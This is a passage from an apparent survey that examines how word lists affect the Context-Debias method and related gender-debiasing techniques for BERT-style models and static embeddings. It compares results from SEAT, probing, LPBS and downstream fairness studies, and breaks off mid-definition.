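"Gay" is a doubtful marker of masculinity, since it also describes women. Because it is on the attribute list, the loss pushes target words such as "pretty" and "makeup" away from it, which might weaken a stereotype about gay men. But its inclusion also means that the drift penalty keeps embeddings in sentences containing "gay" close to their original values, which tends to preserve any stereotypes they encode.

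The target list includes "terrorist", and the loss penalises its similarity to gendered words but not its association with a religion or an ethnic group. The list also includes "strong", which in news commentary probably describes economies and currencies more often than people. Each of those sentences still adds terms to the loss, so a common adjective could take up much of the training while doing little to remove gender stereotypes.

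"Maid" appears on both lists, which makes the objective contradict itself. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the embeddings of "maid" in its $n$ sentences at one layer, and let $v$ be their average. As an attribute word, "maid" supplies the vector $v$. As a target word, it should be orthogonal to every attribute vector, including $v$. But the average of the dot products $v \cdot e_j$ is $v \cdot v$, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so

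$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(v \cdot e_j)^2 \;\geq\; \lVert v \rVert^4$$

If the average is recalculated as the model changes, this part of the loss can reach zero only if the average embedding of "maid" shrinks to zero, but the drift penalty penalises changes to the word's embeddings. One word on both lists will not spoil the training, but it suggests that nobody checked the lists against each other.

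### What the lists leave out

The printed attribute words contain no given names. "Mary" and "John" are common enough that the tokeniser should keep them whole, so the full list probably has no names either. If so, the debiasing does not directly penalise associations with names.

The printed list also has no words for people who are neither men nor women, such as "nonbinary". Tokpo and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to binary gender, and Antoniak and Mimno warn more generally that reducing gender to two extremes can distort a study and entrench the categories. The restriction comes from the lists, so a user could add "nonbinary" to the attribute words without changing the formula. Singular "they" would be harder to include, because most occurrences of "they" are plural and the averaged vector would mainly represent groups.

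### The random baseline

Kaneko and Bollegala tested whether Context-Debias works because of the words on its lists or because any training of this kind would have a similar effect. They pooled the attribute and target words and drew new attribute and target lists from the pool at random, so "nurse" might serve as an attribute word and "uncle" as a target. They then ran the recommended version of the method with the new lists.

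One of their tests uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Following earlier work by Dev and colleagues, they generated sentence pairs by putting occupations and gendered words into a template. A made-up example is "The accountant bought a car" followed by "The man bought a car". The correct answer is neutral because the first sentence does not reveal the accountant's gender, but a model that associates accountants with men may lean towards entailment.

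The net-neutral score is the average probability that the model gives to the neutral answer. If $n_m$ is that probability for pair $m$ and there are $M$ pairs, then

$$NN = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m$$

An unbiased model would score 1, or 100 when the result is expressed as a percentage. Two related scores give the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable answer and the share for which its probability is at least 0.7. Kaneko and Bollegala report the following results for BERT:

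| Version of BERT | Net neutral | Neutral most probable | Neutral at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 |
| Random assignment | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 |
| Proper lists | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 |

Random assignment raised the net-neutral score by 3.5 points, about two thirds of the 5.5-point gain from the proper lists. The proportion is similar for the 0.7 threshold. Random assignment also scored slightly higher on net neutral than the method of Dev and colleagues, which removes a gender direction from the first layer and scored 85.5. The share of pairs for which neutral was the most probable answer hardly changed in any version, so the training mostly made BERT more confident in answers that were already correct.

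The SEAT results cover five models. Each cell below gives the score for the original model, then for random assignment, then for the proper lists. A negative score means the measured association runs against the stereotype.

| Model | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04 / 1.16 / 0.68 | 0.18 / −0.08 / −0.09 | 0.81 / −0.29 / 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21 / 1.39 / 0.51 | 1.34 / 0.40 / 0.15 | 1.01 / 0.39 / 0.02 |
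| ALBERT | 0.30 / 0.41 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.34 / 0.02 | 1.12 / 1.08 / 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26 / 1.35 / 0.70 | 0.31 / 0.66 / −0.83 | 0.74 / −0.25 / −0.66 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16 / 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.10 | 0.04 / −0.22 / 0.15 |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that random words debias BERT to some extent but are not effective on the other models, and that careful selection of the target words is essential. The strongest support comes from SEAT-6, where random assignment worsened the score in all five models, while the proper lists improved it in four. Random assignment had little effect on ALBERT's score in any test.

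The other results are less clear. On SEAT-8, random assignment brought BERT's score closer to zero than the proper lists did. It also cut two of RoBERTa's three scores by more than half, although all three remained statistically significant. For DistilBERT, the proper lists pushed two scores well below zero, and one ended up further from zero than it began. If results vary with the random seed, as Joniak and Aizawa suggested, small differences between the columns may not mean much.

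Random assignment also keeps part of the original method's effect, because the pool contains only gendered and stereotyped words. If the pool holds 446 attribute words and 166 target words, the sizes given in 2019, about 73% of it is gendered. A random target word and a random attribute word then have about a 40% chance of coming from different original lists (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). The penalty on a pair is the same if the roles are swapped, so treating "uncle" as a target and "nurse" as an attribute still pushes the two apart. Roughly two fifths of the pairs in the random baseline therefore work towards the original goal, which may explain part of the improvement on the inference test.

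Most of the remaining pairs consist of two gendered words, such as "she" and "uncle". Pushing these apart doesn't remove any stereotype, but it may weaken gender information in general, which could also make a model answer "neutral" more confidently.

The baseline tests whether it matters which words are treated as gendered and which as stereotyped. It does not compare two plausible lists, because its words come from the same pool as the proper lists. It cannot show, for instance, whether results would change without the animals and noble titles, or with a different set of occupations. To find out, one would train the same model on the same corpus with several plausible lists, repeat each run with different random seeds, and evaluate every version on the same words. Kaneko and Bollegala did not run this comparison.

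### How a bias measurement changes with its words

Studies of bias measurement have compared plausible word lists in much more detail. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) measured the gender bias of 320 professions using each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs separately. It used the static Google News embeddings and four common measures, two of which are equivalent when there is only one pair.

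Whether a profession leaned male or female often depended on which of the ten pairs was used. Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement between pairs with a kappa score, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the bias measure. With one measure, "surgeon" came out as male when the pair was she/he and as female when it was woman/man. Switching from one pair to another also changed the size of a profession's bias score by more than one standard deviation (calculated over about 48,000 common words) in 66% to 71% of cases.

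Even capitalising a word or making it plural changed the results. Under one measure, capitalising "gal/guy" reduced the agreement to 0.03, almost chance. With the pair "she/he", "surgeon" was classed as male but "surgeons" as female.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 26 animal names that are gendered by definition, such as "hen" and "rooster". One measure classed "bull" as female when it used the word pair woman/man. They suggest that some errors arise because an animal name may refer to both sexes. This problem may also affect the Context-Debias attribute list, which treats "bull", "rooster" and "lion" as masculine words just like "man".

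Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how a researcher could exploit this instability in WEAT, the test for static embeddings from which May and colleagues derived SEAT. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2, the maximum, in both cases. This is unavoidable when each group contains a single target word, because the difference between two numbers is always twice their standard deviation, however small the difference is.

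They also found that word frequency can create an apparent bias. In the static models they analysed, frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 4, and its dot product is 6 with both a masculine word's vector of length 3 and a feminine word's vector of length 2. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives 0.5 for the masculine word and 0.75 for the feminine word, so the neutral word appears to lean feminine. Common pairs such as "man" and "woman" occur about equally often in most corpora, so the problem is easy to miss, but longer lists may contain less balanced pairs.

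### Pairing, similarity and corpus

Antoniak and Mimno examined whole lists instead of single pairs, collecting 178 seed sets, as the measurement literature calls such lists, from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers had reused seeds from earlier bias research, often without checking that the words suited the new texts. Some seeds contained the bias they were supposed to detect. A set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so any text would appear to link housework with women.

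To see how much the seeds matter, they trained static embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two collections of Goodreads book reviews. They trained each model on 20 resampled versions of its corpus to separate real differences from noise.

They first found that results can depend on how the words are paired. With the ten original pairs, such as she/he and woman/man, a single direction accounted for much of the variation among the differences between paired words. When they kept the same 20 words but shuffled the partners, no direction dominated, and the words at the two ends of the strongest direction no longer divided clearly into feminine and masculine. But for words about social class, one direction explained more of the variation after shuffling than before, and for sets of names shuffling made no significant difference.

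A second factor is the similarity of the two sets. Antoniak and Mimno tested this with artificial sets, each made up of a randomly chosen word and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar two sets were, the less of the variation a single direction could explain (a correlation of −0.67 on the Wikipedia articles). Two sets of food words, for example, are hard to separate because they have nearly everything in common.

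The third factor is the corpus. One test measured how closely six sets of "female" words were associated with unpleasantness in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history and biography. The six sets gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews, so a researcher could find a large difference between the genres or none, depending on the set used. One set consisted of stereotypically female occupations such as "nanny", so it was not a list of words for women like the others, but results also varied among the other five.

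Antoniak and Mimno also tested the gendered words of Zhao and colleagues, the same list that Context-Debias uses. They derived a gender direction from the difference between the average feminine and average masculine vectors, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and calculated how far apart the two sets were on average in that ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the list scored 0.375 on the Wikipedia articles. A list of only eight words for each gender, all family terms and pronouns such as "sister", "aunt" and "she", scored 0.909.

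The longer list gave a much less distinct gender direction than the short one, probably because some of its entries were rare or loosely gendered, although the test did not isolate the cause. Antoniak and Mimno cite earlier work that found small improvements from using more pairs, so longer lists are not necessarily worse.

The following year, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, confirmed most of these findings in a replication, after rewriting the code from scratch because the original was not public. They again found that shuffled pairs usually gave a less meaningful direction and that different lists for the same concept gave different measurements. The effect of similarity was less general than it had seemed. More similar sets explained less variation in the Wikipedia and New York Times texts, but in the Goodreads reviews the trend was almost absent or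 slightly positive.

### Changing the list and debiasing again

*The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2019) is more relevant to Context-Debias because it used contextual embeddings from BERT and an older model, ELMo, and repeated the debiasing with different words. A contextual model gives each word many embeddings, so principal component analysis works even for a single pair of words.

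The first principal component separated "man" from "woman" cleanly when they were the only pair. Adding Mary/John made it mainly separate names from ordinary nouns, and adding boy/girl instead made it separate adults from children. A made-up example with a gender axis and an age axis shows why. Let "man" be (1, 2), "woman" (−1, 2), "boy" (1, −2) and "girl" (−1, −2). The variance is 1 along the gender axis and 4 along the age axis, so age is the first principal component. A method that removes only this component would remove age and leave gender untouched.

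Sedoc and Ungar used a gentler technique, conceptor debiasing, which shrinks each direction according to how much the listed words vary along it. If the variance in a direction is $\sigma$, the method multiplies a word's component in that direction by

$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma + \alpha^{-2}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the toy words lead the method to halve the gender component and reduce the age component to a fifth. It therefore removes more age than gender, even though every word on the list was chosen for its gender.

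They solved this by dividing the list into groups of similar words, computing a conceptor for each group and then combining the conceptors. In the toy example, once each pair's average is subtracted, man/woman varies only in gender, and so does boy/girl. Combining the two pairs' conceptors by their rule reduces the gender component to a third and leaves age unchanged, even though only the grouping of the words has changed.

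For BERT, Sedoc and Ungar compared debiasing with he/she, with boy/girl, with all four words in one list, and with both pairs kept as separate groups. They reported the best results from separate groups. Their evidence is plots of a few words, such as "career" and "family", without bias scores, so it shows that the list can change the result but not by how much.

They also found that intuition is an unreliable way to choose words. In ELMo, the directions derived from "John" and "Mary" separated "man" from "woman" well, but those derived from "male" and "female" did not. They explain that writers seldom use "male" and "female" on their own to refer to people, and instead use them for animals or to mark an exception to a stereotype, as in "male model".

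### From measuring bias to removing it

Some of these problems do not affect Context-Debias. Its loss uses no pairs, so shuffling the partners would change nothing. It also does not look for a principal component, so a larger group of names could not shift it from gender to the difference between names and nouns. But if "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" are all on the list, a target word orthogonal to all four has lost its components along both gender and age. "Nanny" would lose some of its connection with children as well as with women. A mixed list can therefore make a direction-based method miss gender, whereas Context-Debias is more likely to remove too much.

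Similar word lists make a gender direction hard to find, but in Context-Debias they increase the share of the penalty that falls on content common to both genders.

A word's frequency also affects its influence on the loss, because attribute words with longer vectors produce larger dot products. If a word's embeddings scatter around a typical vector, averaging many of them cancels most of the scatter, but averaging two or three leaves much of it. A rare word's average therefore has a greater expected squared length, other things being equal. "Sorcerer" could in principle influence the loss more than an equally gendered word that occurs hundreds of times.

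The instability that Zhang and colleagues found would disappear for listed words if Context-Debias fully achieved its aim, because a target word orthogonal to "she", "he", "woman" and "man" scores zero whichever pair one uses. In practice, the method moves words only part of the way towards orthogonality, so the remaining bias can still look larger or smaller depending on the pair. SEAT also depends on word lists, so different test words could make debiasing look more or less successful even if the model stayed the same.

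Ethayarajh and colleagues provide the clearest theoretical result about removal, although it concerns projection in static embeddings. They proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting every direction spanned by the differences within a set of word pairs makes all other words unbiased with respect to those pairs. This is equivalent to training the model on a text in which the two members of each pair were interchangeable. One condition is that the embedding reproduces the statistics of its training text without error.

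The guarantee covers only the word pairs used for debiasing. A word debiased with man/woman may still be biased with respect to policeman/policewoman, because the difference between the vectors of the second pair may point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why other researchers could still group words by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs.

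## Does the effect reach words that are not on the lists?

Debiasing with word lists can leave a gender association in place for three reasons. The stereotyped word may be missing from the target list, so training changes it too little. The word that signals gender may be missing from the attribute list, as a first name such as "Amy" probably is in Context-Debias. Or both words may be listed, but the stereotyped word still carries gender information in a form the loss does not penalise. Tokpo and colleagues' prediction concerns missing words. Longer lists could help with those, but not with gender information that remains in words already listed.

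### Stereotyped words missing from the target list

The direct test is to debias with part of a list and measure the bias of the remaining words. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for static embeddings in their workshop paper. Crowdworkers suggested 438 words likely to reflect a gender stereotype, such as "manager" and "nurse". The researchers used a random 350 as the target list and held out the other 88 for testing.

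The method in that paper learns a single matrix $T$ that transforms the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. Let $P$ contain the embeddings of the listed words, one per row, $A$ those of a large set of background words, and $B$ the difference between "he" and "she". With $X = TT^{\top}$, the method minimises

$$\lVert AXA^{\top} - AA^{\top} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert PXB^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

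Each term is a sum of squares. The first penalises changes in the dot products between background words, and the second penalises any dot product between a listed word and the gender direction. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Context-Debias makes a similar trade-off but uses many attribute vectors instead of one direction.

The effect did reach unlisted words, and it was selective. The variance of the 88 held-out words along the line from "he" to "she" fell from 0.02 to 0.001, so their typical spread shrank from about 0.14 to 0.03. The variance of background words that nobody had suggested as stereotyped hardly changed (0.005 before, 0.0055 after). But a matrix can change two groups of words differently only if their embeddings already differ in other ways. The held-out words came from the same crowdworkers answering the same question, so they probably resembled the listed ones closely.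 A stereotyped word more like ordinary vocabulary might have kept its bias.

Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, held out the gendered words as well as the stereotyped ones. They used a standard test of whether static embeddings link science with men and the arts with women. For each test word, they found the four most similar words in a separate embedding space. They debiased with these neighbours alone and kept the original words for testing. The neighbours of the male terms included "man", "nephew" and "grandpa". The automatic search also produced some poor entries, such as "jealously" and "sire" among the female terms.

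One of their three methods, DebiasNet, is fairly close to Context-Debias because it uses both target and attribute words and penalises drift from the original embeddings. It trains a neural network that transforms the whole vocabulary. For a science word $t_1$, an arts word $t_2$ and a gendered word $a$, the debiasing loss is

$$L_D = \bigl( d(t_1', a') - d(t_2', a') \bigr)^2$$

where $d$ is cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) and the dashes mark transformed embeddings. The loss therefore asks only that science and arts words be equally far from each gendered word, not that they be orthogonal to it.

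The other two methods use only the target words. One removes the main direction that separates science from the arts. The other learns a mapping from science words to arts words and averages the mapped space with the original. On the unseen test words, the effect sizes were as follows:

| Embeddings | Original | DebiasNet | Direction removed | Mapping averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
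| CBOW | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

Every method reduced the measured bias for words it had not used, but by very different amounts. DebiasNet removed almost all of it from the fastText embeddings but only about a third from GloVe. One possible reason is that the search for neighbours used a space derived from fastText, so the training words may have been better substitutes for the test words in fastText than in GloVe. Lauscher and colleagues report no scores for the training words, so it is unclear how much weaker the effect was on unseen words.

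Both studies concern static embeddings, where one transformation applies to every word. In a contextual model, debiasing changes parameters that all words share, and the effect on a word also depends on the sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala did not hold out any words. *Gender-tuning*, a related method that builds debiasing into the fine-tuning of pretrained models, also depends on a list of gender-related words. *Gender-tuning* (2023) acknowledges as a limitation, not as an experimental result, that the method cannot cover biases outside that list.

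Kaneko and Bollegala's evaluation contains an unplanned test of unlisted words. SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 measure associations with words such as "algebra", "physics", "poetry" and "sculpture". The stereotype words that Tokpo and colleagues printed from the Context-Debias list include "physicist" and "scientist", but none of the mathematics, science or arts words in these tests. If the full list also lacks them, any improvement on these tests is an effect on unlisted target words.

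By this measure, the effect reaches unlisted words, but unevenly. The SEAT-8 score fell by 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for ALBERT, but only by 26% for BERT. RoBERTa and ALBERT also had the largest losses in general ability, with average scores on five language tasks falling from 80.6 to 68.7 and from 79.2 to 67.5 respectively, so part of the apparent debiasing may be a side effect of damage to the models. Randomly assigned lists also improved some of the same scores, so the choice of target words cannot explain the whole change.

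Tokpo and colleagues ran SEAT on stereotype words from the method's own list, so their results can be roughly compared with Kaneko and Bollegala's for the unlisted words of SEAT-8. The effect size fell by 84% for listed words in the large version of BERT and by 26% for unlisted words in a smaller version. For ALBERT, the reductions were almost the same (86% and 84%). The two papers used different model sizes and different ways of extracting embeddings, so the gap for BERT is only weak evidence that listed words benefit more.

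### First names as unlisted signs of gender

The attribute list of Context-Debias probably contains no first names, so the loss does not directly penalise an association between "nurse" and "Amy". The SEAT tests provide a rough check of whether this matters.

SEAT-6 represents gender by first names, such as Amy, Joan, John and Paul, while SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 use gendered terms. All 16 terms in SEAT-8 except "hers" appear in the part of the attribute list that Tokpo and colleagues printed. If the list covers names poorly, Context-Debias should do worse on SEAT-6. The table below summarises Kaneko and Bollegala's results for the recommended version of the method on five models. The averages are calculated from the absolute value of each score.

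| Test | Words for gender | Average effect size, before and after | Models with significant bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT-6 (career, family) | First names | 0.79, 0.48 | 3, 3 |
| SEAT-7 (mathematics, arts) | Gendered terms | 0.55, 0.24 | 3, 0 |
| SEAT-8 (science, arts) | Gendered terms | 0.74, 0.32 | 4, 1 |

The average fell by 40% on the test with names and by 57% on each of the others. All three models with a significant bias on SEAT-6 still had one afterwards. On the tests with gendered terms, seven significant results fell to one. (The significance test covers only associations in the stereotypical direction, so it did not flag DistilBERT's scores of −0.83 and −0.66, which run the other way.)

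We would expect this pattern if the method worked less well on names because they are not on the list, but there are other explanations. The tests differ in subject as well as in the words for gender, and career and family may be harder to separate from gender than science and the arts. May and colleagues also found that tests with names detect a significant bias more often than tests with group terms, even in models that nobody has debiased. Kaneko and Bollegala tuned their settings on SEAT-6, which complicates the comparison, but tuning should have favoured SEAT-6, so it does not explain why the method did worse there.

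A better comparison would keep the subject fixed and change only the words for gender. May and colleagues created versions of the tests that do this. SEAT-6b replaces the names with gendered terms, while SEAT-7b and SEAT-8b replace the terms with names. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) reports results on all six tests for several debiasing methods, but it has no Context-Debias scores on the alternative versions. The Context-Debias scores it does include are for the weaker sentence-level variant, not the recommended one.

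SentenceDebias, which subtracts gender directions from sentence embeddings, can succeed with one set of gendered words and fail with another, but names are not always the harder case. In the matched tests on science and the arts, it brought BERT's score from 0.40 to −0.08 with gendered terms, but only from 0.64 to 0.54 with names. In those on career and family, it brought the score from 0.48 to −0.10 with names, but overshot zero with gendered terms, moving the score from 0.11 to −0.44.

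Static embeddings provide more direct evidence. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a method by Zhao and colleagues. Context-Debias later reused GN-GloVe's gendered word list. Gonen and Goldberg repeated three standard association tests, on career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. The last two tests normally use words like "girl" and "brother", but they substituted first names because the debiasing methods already handled the usual terms well.

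All three associations were still statistically significant after either method. For GN-GloVe, the p-values ranged from 0.00008 to 0.0064. For hard debiasing, the highest was 0.0467, for science and the arts. Hard debiasing uses ten word pairs, one of which is Mary/John, but including this one pair of names did not remove the associations with other names. Gonen and Goldberg did not report effect sizes before and after debiasing, so their results show that some bias remained but not how much the methods had removed.

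### Stereotypes that survive without the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg's main finding is that bias remains even in words that the methods did debias. Hard debiasing neutralises every word not classed as gendered, so an incomplete target list cannot explain the remaining bias. They argue that a word's component along the gender direction indicates bias but is not the whole of it. Removing that component changes how "nurse" relates to "she" and "he", but most pairs of neutral words stay about as similar as before, so "nurse" remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

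A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how this happens. The first number is the component along the gender direction, and the second is another feature correlated with it in the training text. The word "nurse" is (−1, 2), "receptionist" is (−1, 3), "captain" is (1, −2) and "engineer" is (1, −3). Setting the first number to zero makes all four words neutral by the usual definition, but the second number still divides them into the same two groups.

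To test whether real embeddings behave this way, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from each original embedding, leaving out words on the methods' lists of gendered terms. They then used the k-means algorithm to divide the 1,000 debiased vectors into two clusters, using no gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy after hard debiasing and 85.6% for GN-GloVe, compared with 99.9% and 100% without debiasing. Chance is 50%.

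"Lipstick on a Pig" tested whether a classifier could learn the original bias of some words and apply it to others. It took the 5,000 most biased words, trained the classifier on a random 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 4,000. Accuracy was 88.9% after hard debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. For GN-GloVe it was 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary GloVe embeddings.

A third measurement compared each word's original bias with the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally been male-biased. The two were still correlated after debiasing. For professions, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61 with hard debiasing and from 0.82 to 0.79 with GN-GloVe.

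Some of this surviving structure reflects shared meaning rather than stereotype. The most female-biased words in the hard-debiased vocabulary included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". A useful embedding should group words about motherhood together and words about sport together. The experiments do not separate such shared meaning from unfair association. But Gonen and Goldberg's concern that a CV-screening system could learn to prefer typically male words, even if it never used "he" or "she", applies to both.

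Lauscher and colleagues used the same kind of clustering on their held-out words. After DebiasNet had almost eliminated the measured link with gender in the fastText embeddings, clustering could still separate science words from arts words with 99.8% accuracy. They call this implicit bias, but the label is debatable because science and the arts are different subjects, and a good embedding should distinguish them. Removing the direction between the two sets reduced the accuracy to 62.9%, but it does so by erasing part of the difference between the subjects.

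Context-Debias has the same weakness in principle, because its loss compares target words with attribute words but not with each other. "Nurse" and "receptionist" could both be orthogonal to every attribute vector and still be close together. The orthogonality condition removes more dimensions than hard debiasing does, so the clusters could be weaker, but Gonen and Goldberg's figures come from static embeddings and do not show by how much.

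### Testing Context-Debias with a probe

Tokpo and colleagues designed their probe to detect leftover gender information of this kind in contextual models. They collected sentences containing the attribute or stereotype words and computed the embeddings of those words in each sentence. For stereotype words, they excluded sentences that also contained an attribute word, since "she" in the same sentence could pass gender information to the embedding of "nurse".

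They then trained a linear classifier to tell female from male attribute words, and tested it on words that were not in the training set so that it could not succeed by memorising individual words. After this test, they applied the classifier to the stereotype words, none of which it had seen.

The probe gives two measures of bias. Bias accuracy is the share of stereotype words whose stereotypical gender the classifier predicts correctly, and ideally it would be 0.5. Mean bias confidence is the average distance of the classifier's probability from 0.5:

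$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert p_i - 0.5 \rvert$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to one of the genders for embedding $i$. The result ranges from 0 to 0.5 and measures how decisive the predictions are, whether or not they agree with the stereotype.

The results for the large versions of BERT and ALBERT were:

| Model | Version | Accuracy on attribute words | Bias accuracy | Mean bias confidence |
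|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| BERT | Context-Debias | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| BERT | SentenceDebias | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| BERT | Counterfactual data | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| ALBERT | Original | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| ALBERT | Context-Debias | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| ALBERT | SentenceDebias | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| ALBERT | Counterfactual data | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

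Context-Debias cut the classifier's above-chance accuracy by more than half in both models, while leaving the gender of attribute words almost perfectly detectable. On bias accuracy, it was the best method for BERT and tied for best on ALBERT. However, the average probability that the classifier assigned to its predicted gender for BERT fell only from 0.70 to 0.66. Together with the lower accuracy, this suggests that training moved some words to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary instead of making them neutral.

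SentenceDebias had the opposite effect, making the predictions very uncertain but hardly changing the share that were correct. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that such a method hides bias, because even a faint signal can be enough for a later classifier to tell the genders apart.

A randomisation test checked whether the accuracies reflected real stereotypes. Each of its 100 rounds divided the stereotype words into two random groups, labelled one female and the other male, and recalculated the accuracy. A t-test then compared the average of these results with the accuracy for the real groups. The p-values for Context-Debias were about $10^{-51}$ for BERT and $10^{-48}$ for ALBERT.

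The p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The t-test measures whether the average of the random results differs from the real one, and more rounds would make the p-value smaller still. It does not give the probability that a random grouping would do as well as the real one. The p-values imply that the real accuracy was about three standard deviations from the random average in both models, which is still good evidence of remaining bias.

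The two groups also differ in size, with about 20 female stereotypes and 30 male ones in Tokpo and colleagues' printed lists. A classifier that labelled every word male would therefore be right for nearly 60% of them. Unless the two groups count equally in the score, an accuracy of 0.62 could be closer to chance than it appears. The randomisation test accounts for this only if the random groups have the same sizes as the real ones.

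In another respect, the probe may underestimate how much gender information remains. It learns gender from attribute words, so it can detect gender in "nurse" only if "nurse" encodes it the way "mother" and "father" do. Context-Debias trains target words away from exactly those attribute words. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier learned from the stereotyped words themselves and could use any feature that distinguished them, such as the second number in the toy example. Training a probe this way on embeddings from Context-Debias might reveal more.

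The probe's attribute and stereotype words both come from the lists that Context-Debias uses, so missing words cannot explain any gender information that the probe finds. That information remained even though the loss directly penalised the relevant associations, perhaps because the drift penalty limited the changes or because training was incomplete. Adding words to the lists would not by itself remove it. To test unlisted words with the same probe, one could leave some stereotype words out of the debiasing and compare their bias accuracy with that of the listed ones.

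### When the measures disagree

Tokpo and colleagues also compared SEAT with the log probability bias score, or LPBS, which uses a model's word predictions. Given a template such as "_ is a doctor", BERT assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap. Some words are more probable than others in any sentence, so the score first divides by the word's prior probability, $P(w)$, which is its probability when the template does not reveal the stereotype word. For an attribute word $w$ and a stereotype word $x$, the association is

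$$ls(w, x) = \log \frac{P(w \mid x)}{P(w)}$$

The bias for a pair such as she/he is the difference between the two associations. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.6 before "is a nurse" and a prior of 0.2, while "he" has a probability of 0.1 and a prior of 0.4. The associations are the natural logarithms of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the difference is about 2.5. LPBS combines the sizes of these differences across all the stereotype words and attribute pairs, so a lower score is better.

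Tokpo and colleagues also calculated a reversed version, which fixes the attribute word and measures the probability of the stereotype word. They caution that this version is harder to apply because the tokeniser splits many stereotype words into fragments. The scores before and after Context-Debias were:

| Model | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Reversed LPBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 1.675, 0.260 | 1.301, 1.650 | 0.886, 1.180 |
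| ALBERT-large | 1.715, 0.244 | 0.870, 1.343 | 0.446, 0.346 |

SEAT scores improved greatly in both models, but standard LPBS rose by 27% for BERT and 54% for ALBERT. Reversed LPBS rose for BERT and fell for ALBERT. SentenceDebias again showed the opposite pattern. LPBS fell from 1.301 to 0.514 for BERT, while SEAT stayed at 1.675.

The Context-Debias loss offers a plausible explanation. SEAT measures how similar the embeddings of stereotype words are to those of attribute words. The loss penalises nearly the same similarity, and SEAT was run here on words from the same lists. However, when BERT fills the gap in "_ is a nurse", it predicts the missing word from the embedding at the gap, not from the embedding of "nurse". Token-level debiasing does not penalise the embedding at the gap, and the loss does not require the model to give "she" and "he" equal probabilities. The associations can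 therefore disappear from the embeddings of the listed words but persist, or even grow, in the model's predictions about those words.

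## Does the effect carry over to practical tasks and other subject areas?

Context-Debias changes a general-purpose model, which developers then fine-tune for a particular task. Tokpo and colleagues tested whether the finished systems treat women and men more equally than systems built on the original model, and found almost no improvement. A study of more models and tasks found that bias sometimes increased.

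### Occupations and toxic comments

Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and ALBERT for two tasks. The first was predicting occupations from online biographies in the Bias-in-Bios dataset, using only the seven occupations with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. The second was detecting toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, which includes ratings of each comment's toxicity and of the perceived gender of the people it is about. They used ten-fold evaluation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a system trained on the rest.

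They also prepared two altered versions of the training data. Scrubbing deletes gendered words and names. Swapping applies counterfactual data augmentation to the task's own texts, including their names, and gives each swapped copy the original's correct answer. Both methods also depend on word lists, and the scrubbing list includes all of Kaneko and Bollegala's gendered words.

The first of their two main fairness measures is the true-positive-rate gap. For an occupation, it is the difference between the shares of women and men in that occupation whom the system classifies correctly:

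$$\text{TPRD} = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, A = a) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, A = a')$$

Here $y = 1$ means the person has the occupation, $\hat{y} = 1$ means the system predicts it, and $a$ and $a'$ are the two genders. If a system recognises 90% of male surgeons and 76% of female ones, the size of the gap is 0.14.

The second measure, counterfactual fairness, compares each test text $x_i$ with a copy $x_i'$ in which the gendered words are swapped. It is the average change in the probability of a given answer $y_i$:

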